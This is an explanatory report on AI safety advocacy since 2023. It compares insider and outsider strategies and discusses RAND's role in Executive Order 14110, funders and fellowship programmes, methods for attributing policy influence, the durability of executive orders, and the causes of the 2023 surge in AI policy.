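# What insider and outsider strategies for AI safety have achieved since 2023

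## Two strategies and the tools they used

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse or the loss of human control over very capable systems. Concern about losing control is what most distinguishes the field. Much of the work is technical research. The rest is political work to change what governments require and what companies do, especially with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The political work stayed small until 2023, when a US president issued a broad executive order on AI safety and Britain hosted the first international summit about it.

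Advocates have since used two strategies. An insider strategy seeks change through private advice, staff positions, technical help and negotiation with officials or companies. An outsider strategy seeks it through public pressure, including open letters, media work, protest, mass contact with lawmakers, and elections.

Insider and outsider strategies are not unique to AI. Marsh, Toke and colleagues, in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, credit the distinction to the political scientist Wyn Grant, who used it in 1978 to classify groups. Later researchers mostly use it to classify what groups do. Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers, for example on advisory boards or through personal contacts, and outside lobbying as trying to reach the same people indirectly by mobilising public opinion.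 De Bruycker and Beyers (2018), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, draw the same distinction. Classifying activities is the better choice because, according to the studies that Tresch reviews, most groups rely on a standard set of inside tactics and add selected outside ones.

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, was clearly doing insider work in 2023 when it helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's instruction to federal agencies on AI. Accounts differ on how much it helped. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposed the order, described two of them in a hostile letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. A RAND spokesperson had said that it gave initial recommendations for some provisions. The news outlet Politico had reported that RAND provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the part of the order that made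 developers of powerful models report their training and safety tests to the government. Cruz had an interest in making RAND's role look large, but even the spokesperson's account fits the insider strategy of giving officials expert help out of public view.

In 2025, Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers. He had been to a short, small demonstration and thought it useless against a company. "You pressure them by getting some immediate attention," he told Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Unlike a memo, which can work if one official reads it, a hunger strike has to attract attention to achieve anything.

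### Between the two

Most advocacy falls somewhere between joining a drafting session and going on hunger strike, and the terms "insider" and "outsider" combine several distinctions. The co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, separates three: whether advocates work inside or outside institutions, how visible their work is to the public, and whether they target the executive (ministers, officials, regulators) or the legislature. Quiet work usually targets ministries and public campaigns usually target parliaments, but other combinations are possible.

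ControlAI, a campaign group in London, combines insider and outsider tactics. Its staff brief members of the UK Parliament in private, usually ones who don't run a ministry, and ask them to back its campaign in public. CeSIA combines the tactics differently. It estimates that about 70% of its work is invisible to the public, consisting of memos and letters each written for a single policymaker. It also initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal for international limits on AI. In private conversations, it uses a poll of French voters to assure political advisers that they can safely support a measure.

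AI safety advocates have a diffuse public cause, yet Transformer recounts that they worked mostly behind the scenes, in jobs at AI companies, in government posts and at think tanks. Tresch reports a widespread expectation in lobbying research that groups with such causes will rely on outside lobbying, partly because they lack regular access to policymakers and partly because they must keep their scattered supporters loyal. Inside work is easier for groups such as trade associations, whose members have concentrated interests and expertise that officials want. AI safety advocates could probably work inside because they had similar resources, namely a large funder and technical knowledge that few officials had in 2023.

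### The main actors

That funder is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and reports directing more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) records a $2.5 million grant to RAND for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He chose to fund a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before he joined RAND in July 2022 (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Jason Matheny*).

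The movement of staff between think tanks and government is a large part of the insider strategy, and the most criticised. In the Biden White House, Matheny recruited Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded and that Open Philanthropy then financed almost entirely. Matheny used a law that lets agencies borrow university staff, so Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), a critical article, reports these details and adds that Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI developer Anthropic. It concedes that such ties do not show donors dictating anyone's opinions, and Buchanan told the newspaper that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

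Two non-profits produced the best-known public warnings of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute organised a letter whose signatories asked developers to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, which also does technical research, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

PauseAI is a network of protest groups that wants an international halt to frontier AI development and forbids members to break the law in its campaigns. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the theory of controlling advanced AI for about two decades before it began arguing publicly for a halt. Encode began as a youth organisation and works mostly on legislation, including bills in California.

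Public First, a political funding group that backs candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, entered later. Its money comes in part from Anthropic and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its opponent is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Because technology money funds both sides, "the industry against the safety movement" is a poor description of the election fight.

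### Four policy tools and who can undo them

Advocates using either strategy usually sought measures in one of four legal forms, and a measure's form determines who can revoke it.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can revoke it just as quickly. After a revocation, agencies may keep the staff they hired and the guidance they published, but they are no longer instructed to continue the work. In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes in the letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, RAND researchers warned that the order their own organisation had worked on "could be overturned by a new president" and asked Congress to consider "more permanent legislative approaches". A new president revoked the order nine months later.

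Executive orders also have limited reach. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler has a stake in the dispute, but the order's reliance on lawsuits and withheld funds is consistent with his claim.

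A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Seven AI developers made such promises at the White House in July 2023. The company itself can drop the promise, reinterpret it or quietly let it lapse. A change of government does not cancel the promise, but it may remove the officials who would have asked about the company's progress.

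A summit declaration is a non-binding text that governments endorse at an international meeting, as they did at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. A government can therefore stop acting on a declaration without withdrawing from it, or refuse to sign the next one.

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, stands until a legislature amends or repeals it or a court strikes it down. That makes it the hardest of the four to remove, but it can still be undone. Colorado adopted an AI Act in 2024, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department challenged in court. Before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based on giving notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports. Federal law can also override state statutes, which is called preemption. Under "floor" preemption, Congress sets a minimum and stricter state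 laws survive, while a broader version would override those too. A statute can also remain in force but have little effect if its regulator lacks the staff or the will to use it.

### Chronology, March 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk |
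| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England |
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado's governor signs the state's AI Act |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Summit in Seoul |
| 1 August 2024 | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill |
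| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Summit in Paris |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate votes down a moratorium on state AI laws |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi |
| 20 March 2026 | White House publishes a framework for federal AI legislation |
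| 14 May 2026 | Colorado's governor signs the replacement for its AI Act |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity |
| 3 November 2026 | US midterm elections |
| 1 December 2026 | Outgoing Congress still sits; the new one takes over in January 2027 |

The middle of the table contains the political reversal. In the narrow sense, this is the change of US government in January 2025. In the wider sense, it is a turn in several capitals from safety towards competitiveness, meaning a strong AI industry with few burdens on it. Britain had no change of government in early 2025, yet in February its ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. By the end of 2025, Transformer reported, the European Union was set to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. In the US, the Atlantic Council's June 2026 commentary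 *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* describes two years of attempts at a hands-off approach, which would put the start before Trump's election. A policy that weakened after January 2025 may therefore have weakened for reasons other than the new president.

The direction later shifted again. In 2026 the White House considered requiring government testing of AI models before release, according to press reports that Encode discussed. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, describes the order that Trump signed on 2 June as on its face a cybersecurity measure, though the order did tell agencies to evaluate advanced cyber capabilities. In November voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the party's leaders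 were eager to investigate AI companies but had not yet agreed on how to organise the work.

Judging what either strategy achieved means asking what governments and companies adopted, how much of it they carried out, what lasted, and who caused it. The answers can differ sharply for a single measure. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, but it stayed in force for less than fifteen months. Finding out what agencies did in that time, and what they kept afterwards, requires checking their records. RAND's share of the credit is harder to determine, because an official who accepts a draft may have already wanted the same provision.

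## How influence and durability can be measured

Claiming that a group changed a policy implies that the policy would have been different without the group. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they have to infer it from drafts, dates, testimony and comparable cases. They also have to specify what changed, because there are several kinds of influence.

A strategy has an agenda effect when it leads officials to treat a subject as something they may have to act on, a content effect when it changes what a policy requires, and a behavioural effect when it changes what agencies or companies then do. One strategy may have the agenda effect and another the content effect. An open letter about extinction might persuade a minister to act on AI without offering a clause that a lawyer could put into a bill. An adviser might later write one for a bill that the minister was going to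 introduce anyway, and companies might then ignore the clause.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes agenda setting from policy adoption, and counts adoption as successful once policymakers have chosen an idea over its competitors and made it official policy. A law that nobody enforces would meet that definition, so behaviour has to be measured separately.

### Process tracing

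Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single event by looking for the evidence each would have left if it were true. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely to appear under one explanation than under another.

The work starts with description, and Collier asks for good snapshots of the situation at specific moments, because nobody can explain how a rule changed without knowing what it was before. For a clause in an executive order, this means dated drafts and a list of who saw them. The researcher then lists the rival explanations, works out what the record should show if each were true, and looks for that evidence, including evidence that would disprove the favoured explanation.

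Collier distinguishes four tests by what passing or failing each one would mean for a hypothesis. The invented examples below use the hypothesis that an order included a reporting rule because of a think tank's memo.

| Test | Invented example | If passed | If failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The think tank met officials while they were drafting | Hypothesis stays relevant | Slightly weaker |
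| Hoop | Officials had the memo before the rule entered the draft | Hypothesis survives, unconfirmed | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | The rule repeats an unusual phrase from the memo | Strongly confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Drafting files show officials rejecting the rule, then adopting it because of the memo | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

Advocates skip the hoop test more often than any other in their accounts. A memo cannot have put a rule in a draft if it arrived after the rule was already there, even if the wording matches closely. Doubly decisive evidence would settle most arguments, but BetterEvaluation, a site on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have any.

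Collier also warns against applying the categories rigidly. A matching phrase is a smoking gun only if it is unusual, and a researcher can judge that only by knowing what else officials were reading. A 2019 addendum to his article recommends Bayesian tools, which use degrees of support instead of the four categories.

Here is how the arithmetic works, with invented numbers throughout. Explanation A is that the memo caused the rule. Explanation B is that officials had already decided on the rule. Before examining the text, a researcher gives them even odds. She then finds that the rule repeats a phrase from the memo. She estimates a 60% chance of such a match if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true, so the match is six times likelier under A. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by that ratio:

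1:1 × (0.60 ÷ 0.10) = 6:1

The probability of A is therefore 6/7, or about 86%. If there had been no match, the ratio would have been 0.40 to 0.90, and the probability of A would have fallen to about 31%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A researcher who started with odds of 4:1 against A would be only 60% confident in A after the same discovery. If half the think tanks in Washington were using the phrase, the match would be nearly as likely under B as under A and would barely change the odds. A second matching phrase from the same memo would not multiply the odds by six again, since an official who borrows one sentence will probably borrow two.

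A policy's text may match a memo's even if officials already wanted the rule, because they may still copy a well-written version of it. In that case, the memo affected the policy's wording but didn't cause the rule.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true. The addendum cites work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together, and AI policy has many possible examples. A public letter could have made a president want to issue an order, and a private memo could have supplied one of its rules. A researcher who forced a choice between the letter and the memo would get a precise answer but rule out the possibility that both mattered.

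### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how pressure and preparation combine, in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, summarise his model as three largely separate streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream contains ideas and worked-out solutions, and the political stream contains conditions that affect what gets attention, such as the national mood. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, in which someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who spend time, energy and resources on joining them policy entrepreneurs.

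Solutions usually have to exist before a policy window opens. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch, and most windows close unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists a new problem, a change of government and a shift in national mood among the things that open one. A window can close because a crisis passes, a key official leaves, or nobody settles on a single proposal.

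On this account, years of quiet drafting with no visible result may be preparation rather than failure, and a campaign with no bill of its own may help someone else's. Credit is also harder to assign, because an open window improves the chances of every proposal that is ready, so the passage of a group's proposal does not show that the group opened the window. Windows can help either side, since a change of government also gives the previous government's opponents an opening.

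Kingdon's model is popular partly because it is loose. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 journal articles applying it between 2014 and 2022, and they report long-standing complaints that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing definitions. After any law passes, a researcher can easily claim that a policy window must have been open. To test the model seriously, researchers have to identify windows from something other than the outcome, and count the windows in which nothing passed.

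### How often lobbying changes anything

Famous victories are a bad guide to what lobbying normally achieves, so Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues studied a sample of issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They drew organisations from the disclosure reports that US lobbyists must file, with more active organisations more likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

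According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and policy change*, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. Defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues recall in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that the richest groups were usually not the most likely to win, largely because rich and poor groups tended to be on the same side.

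A "side" here means everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together. The researchers counted 214 sides, and about 40% of the advocates on them were government officials. This is a reason for caution about insider success stories. If officials often already want what a think tank wants, access to them may result from agreement rather than cause it, which is explanation B in the memo example.

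These findings give a baseline for judging AI safety groups. It is normal for a group to fail to pass a bill. Blocking a policy change should usually be easier than winning one, so defeating a federal override of state AI laws is weaker evidence of a group's power than passing a new federal law would be.

The baseline is imperfect, though. The sample leaned towards issues that involved Congress and probably undercounted matters handled only by agencies or courts, where much insider work on AI took place. The researchers admit that lobbyists who wanted to keep an issue quiet could have named a different one. There were also few rules specific to frontier AI for anyone to defend in 2023.

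### Three ways to get the credit wrong

Private work leaves few traces. A memo that CeSIA writes for one adviser may never become public, so finding no sign of private influence is only weak evidence that there was none. The traces that do come to light are a skewed sample, since hostile investigators look hardest at the groups they already suspect. Public campaigns, by contrast, leave so much material that a researcher can easily mistake activity for effect.

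Groups claim credit, which helps them raise money and recruit. Insiders sometimes have reason to play down their role, to protect an official who would prefer not to be seen as having had help, while opponents may exaggerate that role. The conflicting accounts of RAND's part in Executive Order 14110 differ in this way. Dated documents are better evidence than any of these parties' claims, and so is testimony that embarrasses the person giving it.

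The hardest error to remove comes from timing, because insiders and outsiders react to the same events. When a company releases a startling new system, campaigners write letters, think tanks send memos and ministers call meetings, all within weeks. The letters and memos come before the policy, but the release could have caused all three. The surge of AI policy in 2023 is the obvious example. One remedy is to compare governments that faced the same event but different amounts of lobbying, if such governments exist. Experiments on protest, including those on whether a movement's radical flank helps or hurts its moderates, avoid the timing problem by randomly assigning what participants see, but they mostly measure opinion rather than policy.

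### What makes executive orders last

Explaining why a measure survived takes different evidence from explaining why a government adopted it. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied US executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers the risk that something ends, to relate an order's risk of revocation to its fixed features and to the changing politics around it. Orders made during conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer, which Thrower attributes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* to higher quality and wider consensus.

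Executive Order 14110 does not fit that pattern well. Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, yet his successor revoked it immediately. One exception among thousands of orders proves little, but the evidence for the pattern is also weak. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky found errors in the data, including 65 revocations assigned to the wrong president. Correcting them left the results broadly similar. But when they changed which other factors the model controlled for, they could make the main estimates positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The finding that held up best was that an order is more likely to be revoked when a later president disagrees with the one who issued it.

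The manuscript *Between Two Fires* counts amendments as well as revocations. Presidents eventually revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%. They changed fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress and when the public disapproved of them. In January 2025, Trump's own party controlled both chambers.

These historical rates probably understate the current risk. According to the manuscript, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year and Obama revoked nine of Bush's. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counts 42 Trump orders that Biden revoked in his first 100 days, and 91 Biden orders that Trump revoked in January and February 2025. One of Trump's orders revoked 67 of those 91. Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, so Lawfare is wrong to call Trump's the most extensive set of revocations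 in a single order.

Reagan's order shows that revocation does not necessarily mark the end of an order's effect. It accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data, but Lowande and Poznansky note that the vast majority of the orders it cancelled had already served their purpose. Those orders had remained legally in force for years after they stopped having an effect.

### Four layers of durability

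Durability therefore has to cover more than whether a text is still in force. It has four layers, and any one can fail while the others last.

The text layer is the legal or written commitment. This layer is simple to check for an executive order because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains, a valid order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court voids or revokes it.

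The institution is the body that does the work, whatever it is called. A testing office can outlast the order that led a department to create it if the department has its own legal authority and money to run the office. Some designs make this more likely. Lowande and Poznansky classify most task forces and advisory commissions as easy to reverse, because they typically borrow existing employees or rely on unpaid members who write recommendations. They classify a new centre that spends resources and performs a real function as hard to reverse. Presidents were less likely to revoke a predecessor's orders when the results were hard to undo.

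An institution can keep its name and legal mandate but lose the staff who know how to do the work, and a list of surviving institutions would not show that loss. Lawfare reports, for example, that the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labour disputes, lost 95% of its staff to cuts in 2025 and had four mediators left for all federal disputes.

Practical effect means whether officials still test models, whether companies still hand over results, and whether anyone changes a decision because of those results. This layer matters most and is the hardest to attribute. A developer that keeps testing for dangerous capabilities after a government stops asking may be following a habit that the government created, or responding to customers and insurers who want the tests.

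## What caused the 2023 surge in AI policy

At the start of 2023, neither the United States nor Britain required frontier AI developers to tell the government what their models could do. Ten months later, Biden had ordered developers to report their safety tests, and Britain was setting up a public body to run its own tests. Four common explanations are that public alarm forced governments to act, that safety advocates lobbied quietly, that AI companies wanted rules that suited them, and that officials continued work they had already begun.

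All four could be partly true, and each needs judging separately on why governments acted and on what the resulting texts said.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | NIST, the US standards agency, publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose kind |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
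| 4 April | Biden discusses AI with his science advisers |
| 19 April | A RAND researcher emails a proposal for licensing advanced AI |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 4 May | Heads of four AI companies meet Vice President Harris at the White House |
| 16 May | OpenAI's Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
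| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces an AI safety summit |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 19 September | The same RAND researcher testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 26 October | Biden and his aides review the final text of the order |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |

Everything in the table happened after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and most of it happened after GPT-4 was released. Those products could have prompted much of it, so the order of events rules out some claims about what caused the surge but confirms very few.

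### What officials had already begun

In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out principles on issues such as discrimination and privacy. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that these were recommendations with no federal mandate. NIST's framework, which Congress had requested in a 2020 law, was also voluntary. The government's one forceful measure on AI came on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

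The chip controls came from a small group of officials who believed that computing power determines how capable AI systems become. One of them, Ben Buchanan, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he recalls that the group spent 2021 and 2022 getting the controls adopted while most of the government was preoccupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine. He adds that the policy didn't depend on believing in human-level AI, since the same chips are useful for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. The account makes him look good, but the dates support it, since the controls came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT.

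Much of the executive order's text continued this earlier work. It directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to its framework, and the National Science Foundation to pilot a shared computing resource for researchers, which a task force set up by Congress had planned in January 2023. The rule on reporting safety tests applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as one would expect from officials who had focused on controlling computing power for two years. According to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan told an audience in December 2024 that the order made much of the blueprint's vision more concrete.

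Earlier policy work explains the timing and pace less well. Nothing published in 2022 committed the White House to an order the following year, and the domestic documents imposed no duties on developers. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* that Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled the president telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

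Officials' earlier work is also hard to separate from lobbying as a cause. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents about Jason Matheny's hiring of Buchanan while Matheny worked in the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022. The newspaper connects that hire with the chip controls, not with the drafting of the 2023 order, which Biden signed sixteen months after Matheny had left. But both men came from the same Open Philanthropy-funded think tank. When someone from a network of advocates takes a government job, the proposals they make there are later counted as work that officials had already begun, which hides where the ideas came from.

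### The letters, and what alarmed the president

The Future of Life Institute published its letter eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading developer announced a pause, and neither government imposed one.

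The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, outside audits, and public money for safety research. These proposals drew much less attention, but versions of several appeared in the executive order. This is weak evidence at best that the letter influenced the order, because all of the ideas were already circulating among researchers and think tanks.

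The warnings gained a better-known advocate when Hinton left Google. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI, and he told the New York Times that he had left to speak freely about its dangers. At the end of May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their support made it hard for officials to dismiss that risk as a fear of people who did not understand the technology.

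In a Reuters/Ipsos survey in May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That summer, the Pew Research Center found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. But Pew's question covers everything from job losses to faulty chatbots, and tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT between Pew's two surveys. Neither poll distinguishes the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products.

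Officials gave fairly consistent accounts of what moved Biden, and they hardly mentioned extinction. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing about software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden worried about older people falling for scam calls and thought the government had acted too late on social media. Buchanan remembered Biden calling a fake video of himself a catalyst, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). According to *Arati Prabhakar*, a profile of his science adviser, she showed him ChatGPT about six months before the order, and they had it explain a legal case to a first grader and then turn the case into a song.

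Biden's order was months in the making, and he was alarmed about AI before he saw a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI (Fortune, 2023). A popular anecdote says the film frightened him, but it premiered on 12 July, too late to have caused the order. Reed, who watched it with him at Camp David, did say that it gave the president more to worry about.

Public campaigners gained private access to the administration. Reed hosted Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and his colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology in the spring, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Harris, who had signed the pause letter, later met Biden to discuss regulating AI, as he told NPR in *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023). These meetings are better evidence of influence than the number of signatures on the letter.

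Alarm therefore best explains why the White House hurried, as long as alarm means the reaction of a president and his staff to what the new products could do. The published accounts don't show that the letters caused this alarm. Officials may have had reasons to leave the letters out, since a president looks more in command when he acts on his own curiosity than when he responds to a petition. Alarm also explains the order's emphasis on labelling synthetic content, which Boak and O'Brien trace to Biden's concern about false images and sounds, but it does little to explain the rule about the computing power used in training.

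### What the companies wanted

On 4 May, Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Biden joined them briefly. Buchanan told Washington AI Network that the purpose was to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. Officials then worked on the commitments with the companies, which in July promised measures including red-teaming, or deliberately attacking their own systems to find flaws before release. Biden's executive order built on those promises by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies hand over much more detailed test results.

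Companies had agreed to run safety tests and publish reports on them, and the government then required them to share the results with it. This is the best-documented route to the reporting rule, and neither RAND nor the letters appear in it. An official could have based the requirement on the companies' agreement without help from a think tank.

Companies made it easier for the White House to act, but they did not necessarily cause the order. By Buchanan's account, the White House called the meeting and raised the subject of commitments. A president takes less risk in regulating an industry whose leaders are asking for it, and Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*, wrote that the technology world had spent most of the year waiting for something to happen on regulation.

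On 16 May, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and so favour smaller competitors. Both arguments appear in Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Licensing would be a barrier to smaller companies if they expected to build frontier models themselves, but Levine had a point if they only wanted to build smaller systems.

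The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The order contained no licensing, and Buchanan stressed that it did not limit what companies could develop. This suited the industry, but Biden could hardly have created a general licensing system without Congress, so the lack of licensing is weak evidence that companies influenced the order.

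According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), federal lobbying in 2022 cost the five largest technology companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) almost $69 million in total. That sum covers every subject they lobbied on, from antitrust to tax, so we can't tell from it what caused the surge in AI policy.

Other groups also shaped the order. Boak and O'Brien reported "significant pressure" on the White House from labour and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, and the order had provisions on workers, discrimination and privacy. Attributing the order only to AI companies or only to safety advocates leaves much of its text unexplained.

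### Horizon and RAND

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. Horizon would pay the fellows' salaries while they worked in government or at think tanks. By October 2023, the three senators leading the majority leader's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had one who had come directly from OpenAI.

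Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, given Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect any particular worldview. Heinrich's office said that the senator decided his own policy, Blumenthal's said much the same, and Young's said that its fellow had little involvement in AI.

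Horizon's fellowships do not easily explain the 2023 surge, because most of the placements that Politico described in detail were in Congress, which passed no law on frontier AI that year. Fellows also worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and could have commented on drafts of the executive order, but Politico's evidence that fellows were directly involved in writing policy concerns bills. The access they gained may have had more effect later. The Washington Examiner reported in November 2025 that some fellows had received permanent jobs, and counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

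RAND is a stronger case because, even by its own spokesperson's account, it worked on the order itself. How much it wrote of section 4, which contained the reporting rule, remains disputed. According to the Washington Examiner's 2025 article, Matheny told RAND staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action due from the White House a week later. The timing gives the remark some weight, because he could not yet have been claiming credit for a celebrated success. But he was telling his own staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a clause to writing a report that someone read.

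Cruz went further in the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published. He wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made in congressional testimony. Alstott testified on 19 September, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. The letter's footnote only cites the testimony and the order for comparison, without matching recommendations to clauses. The direction of influence is also unclear. If RAND was already advising on the drafts, Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew were under consideration.

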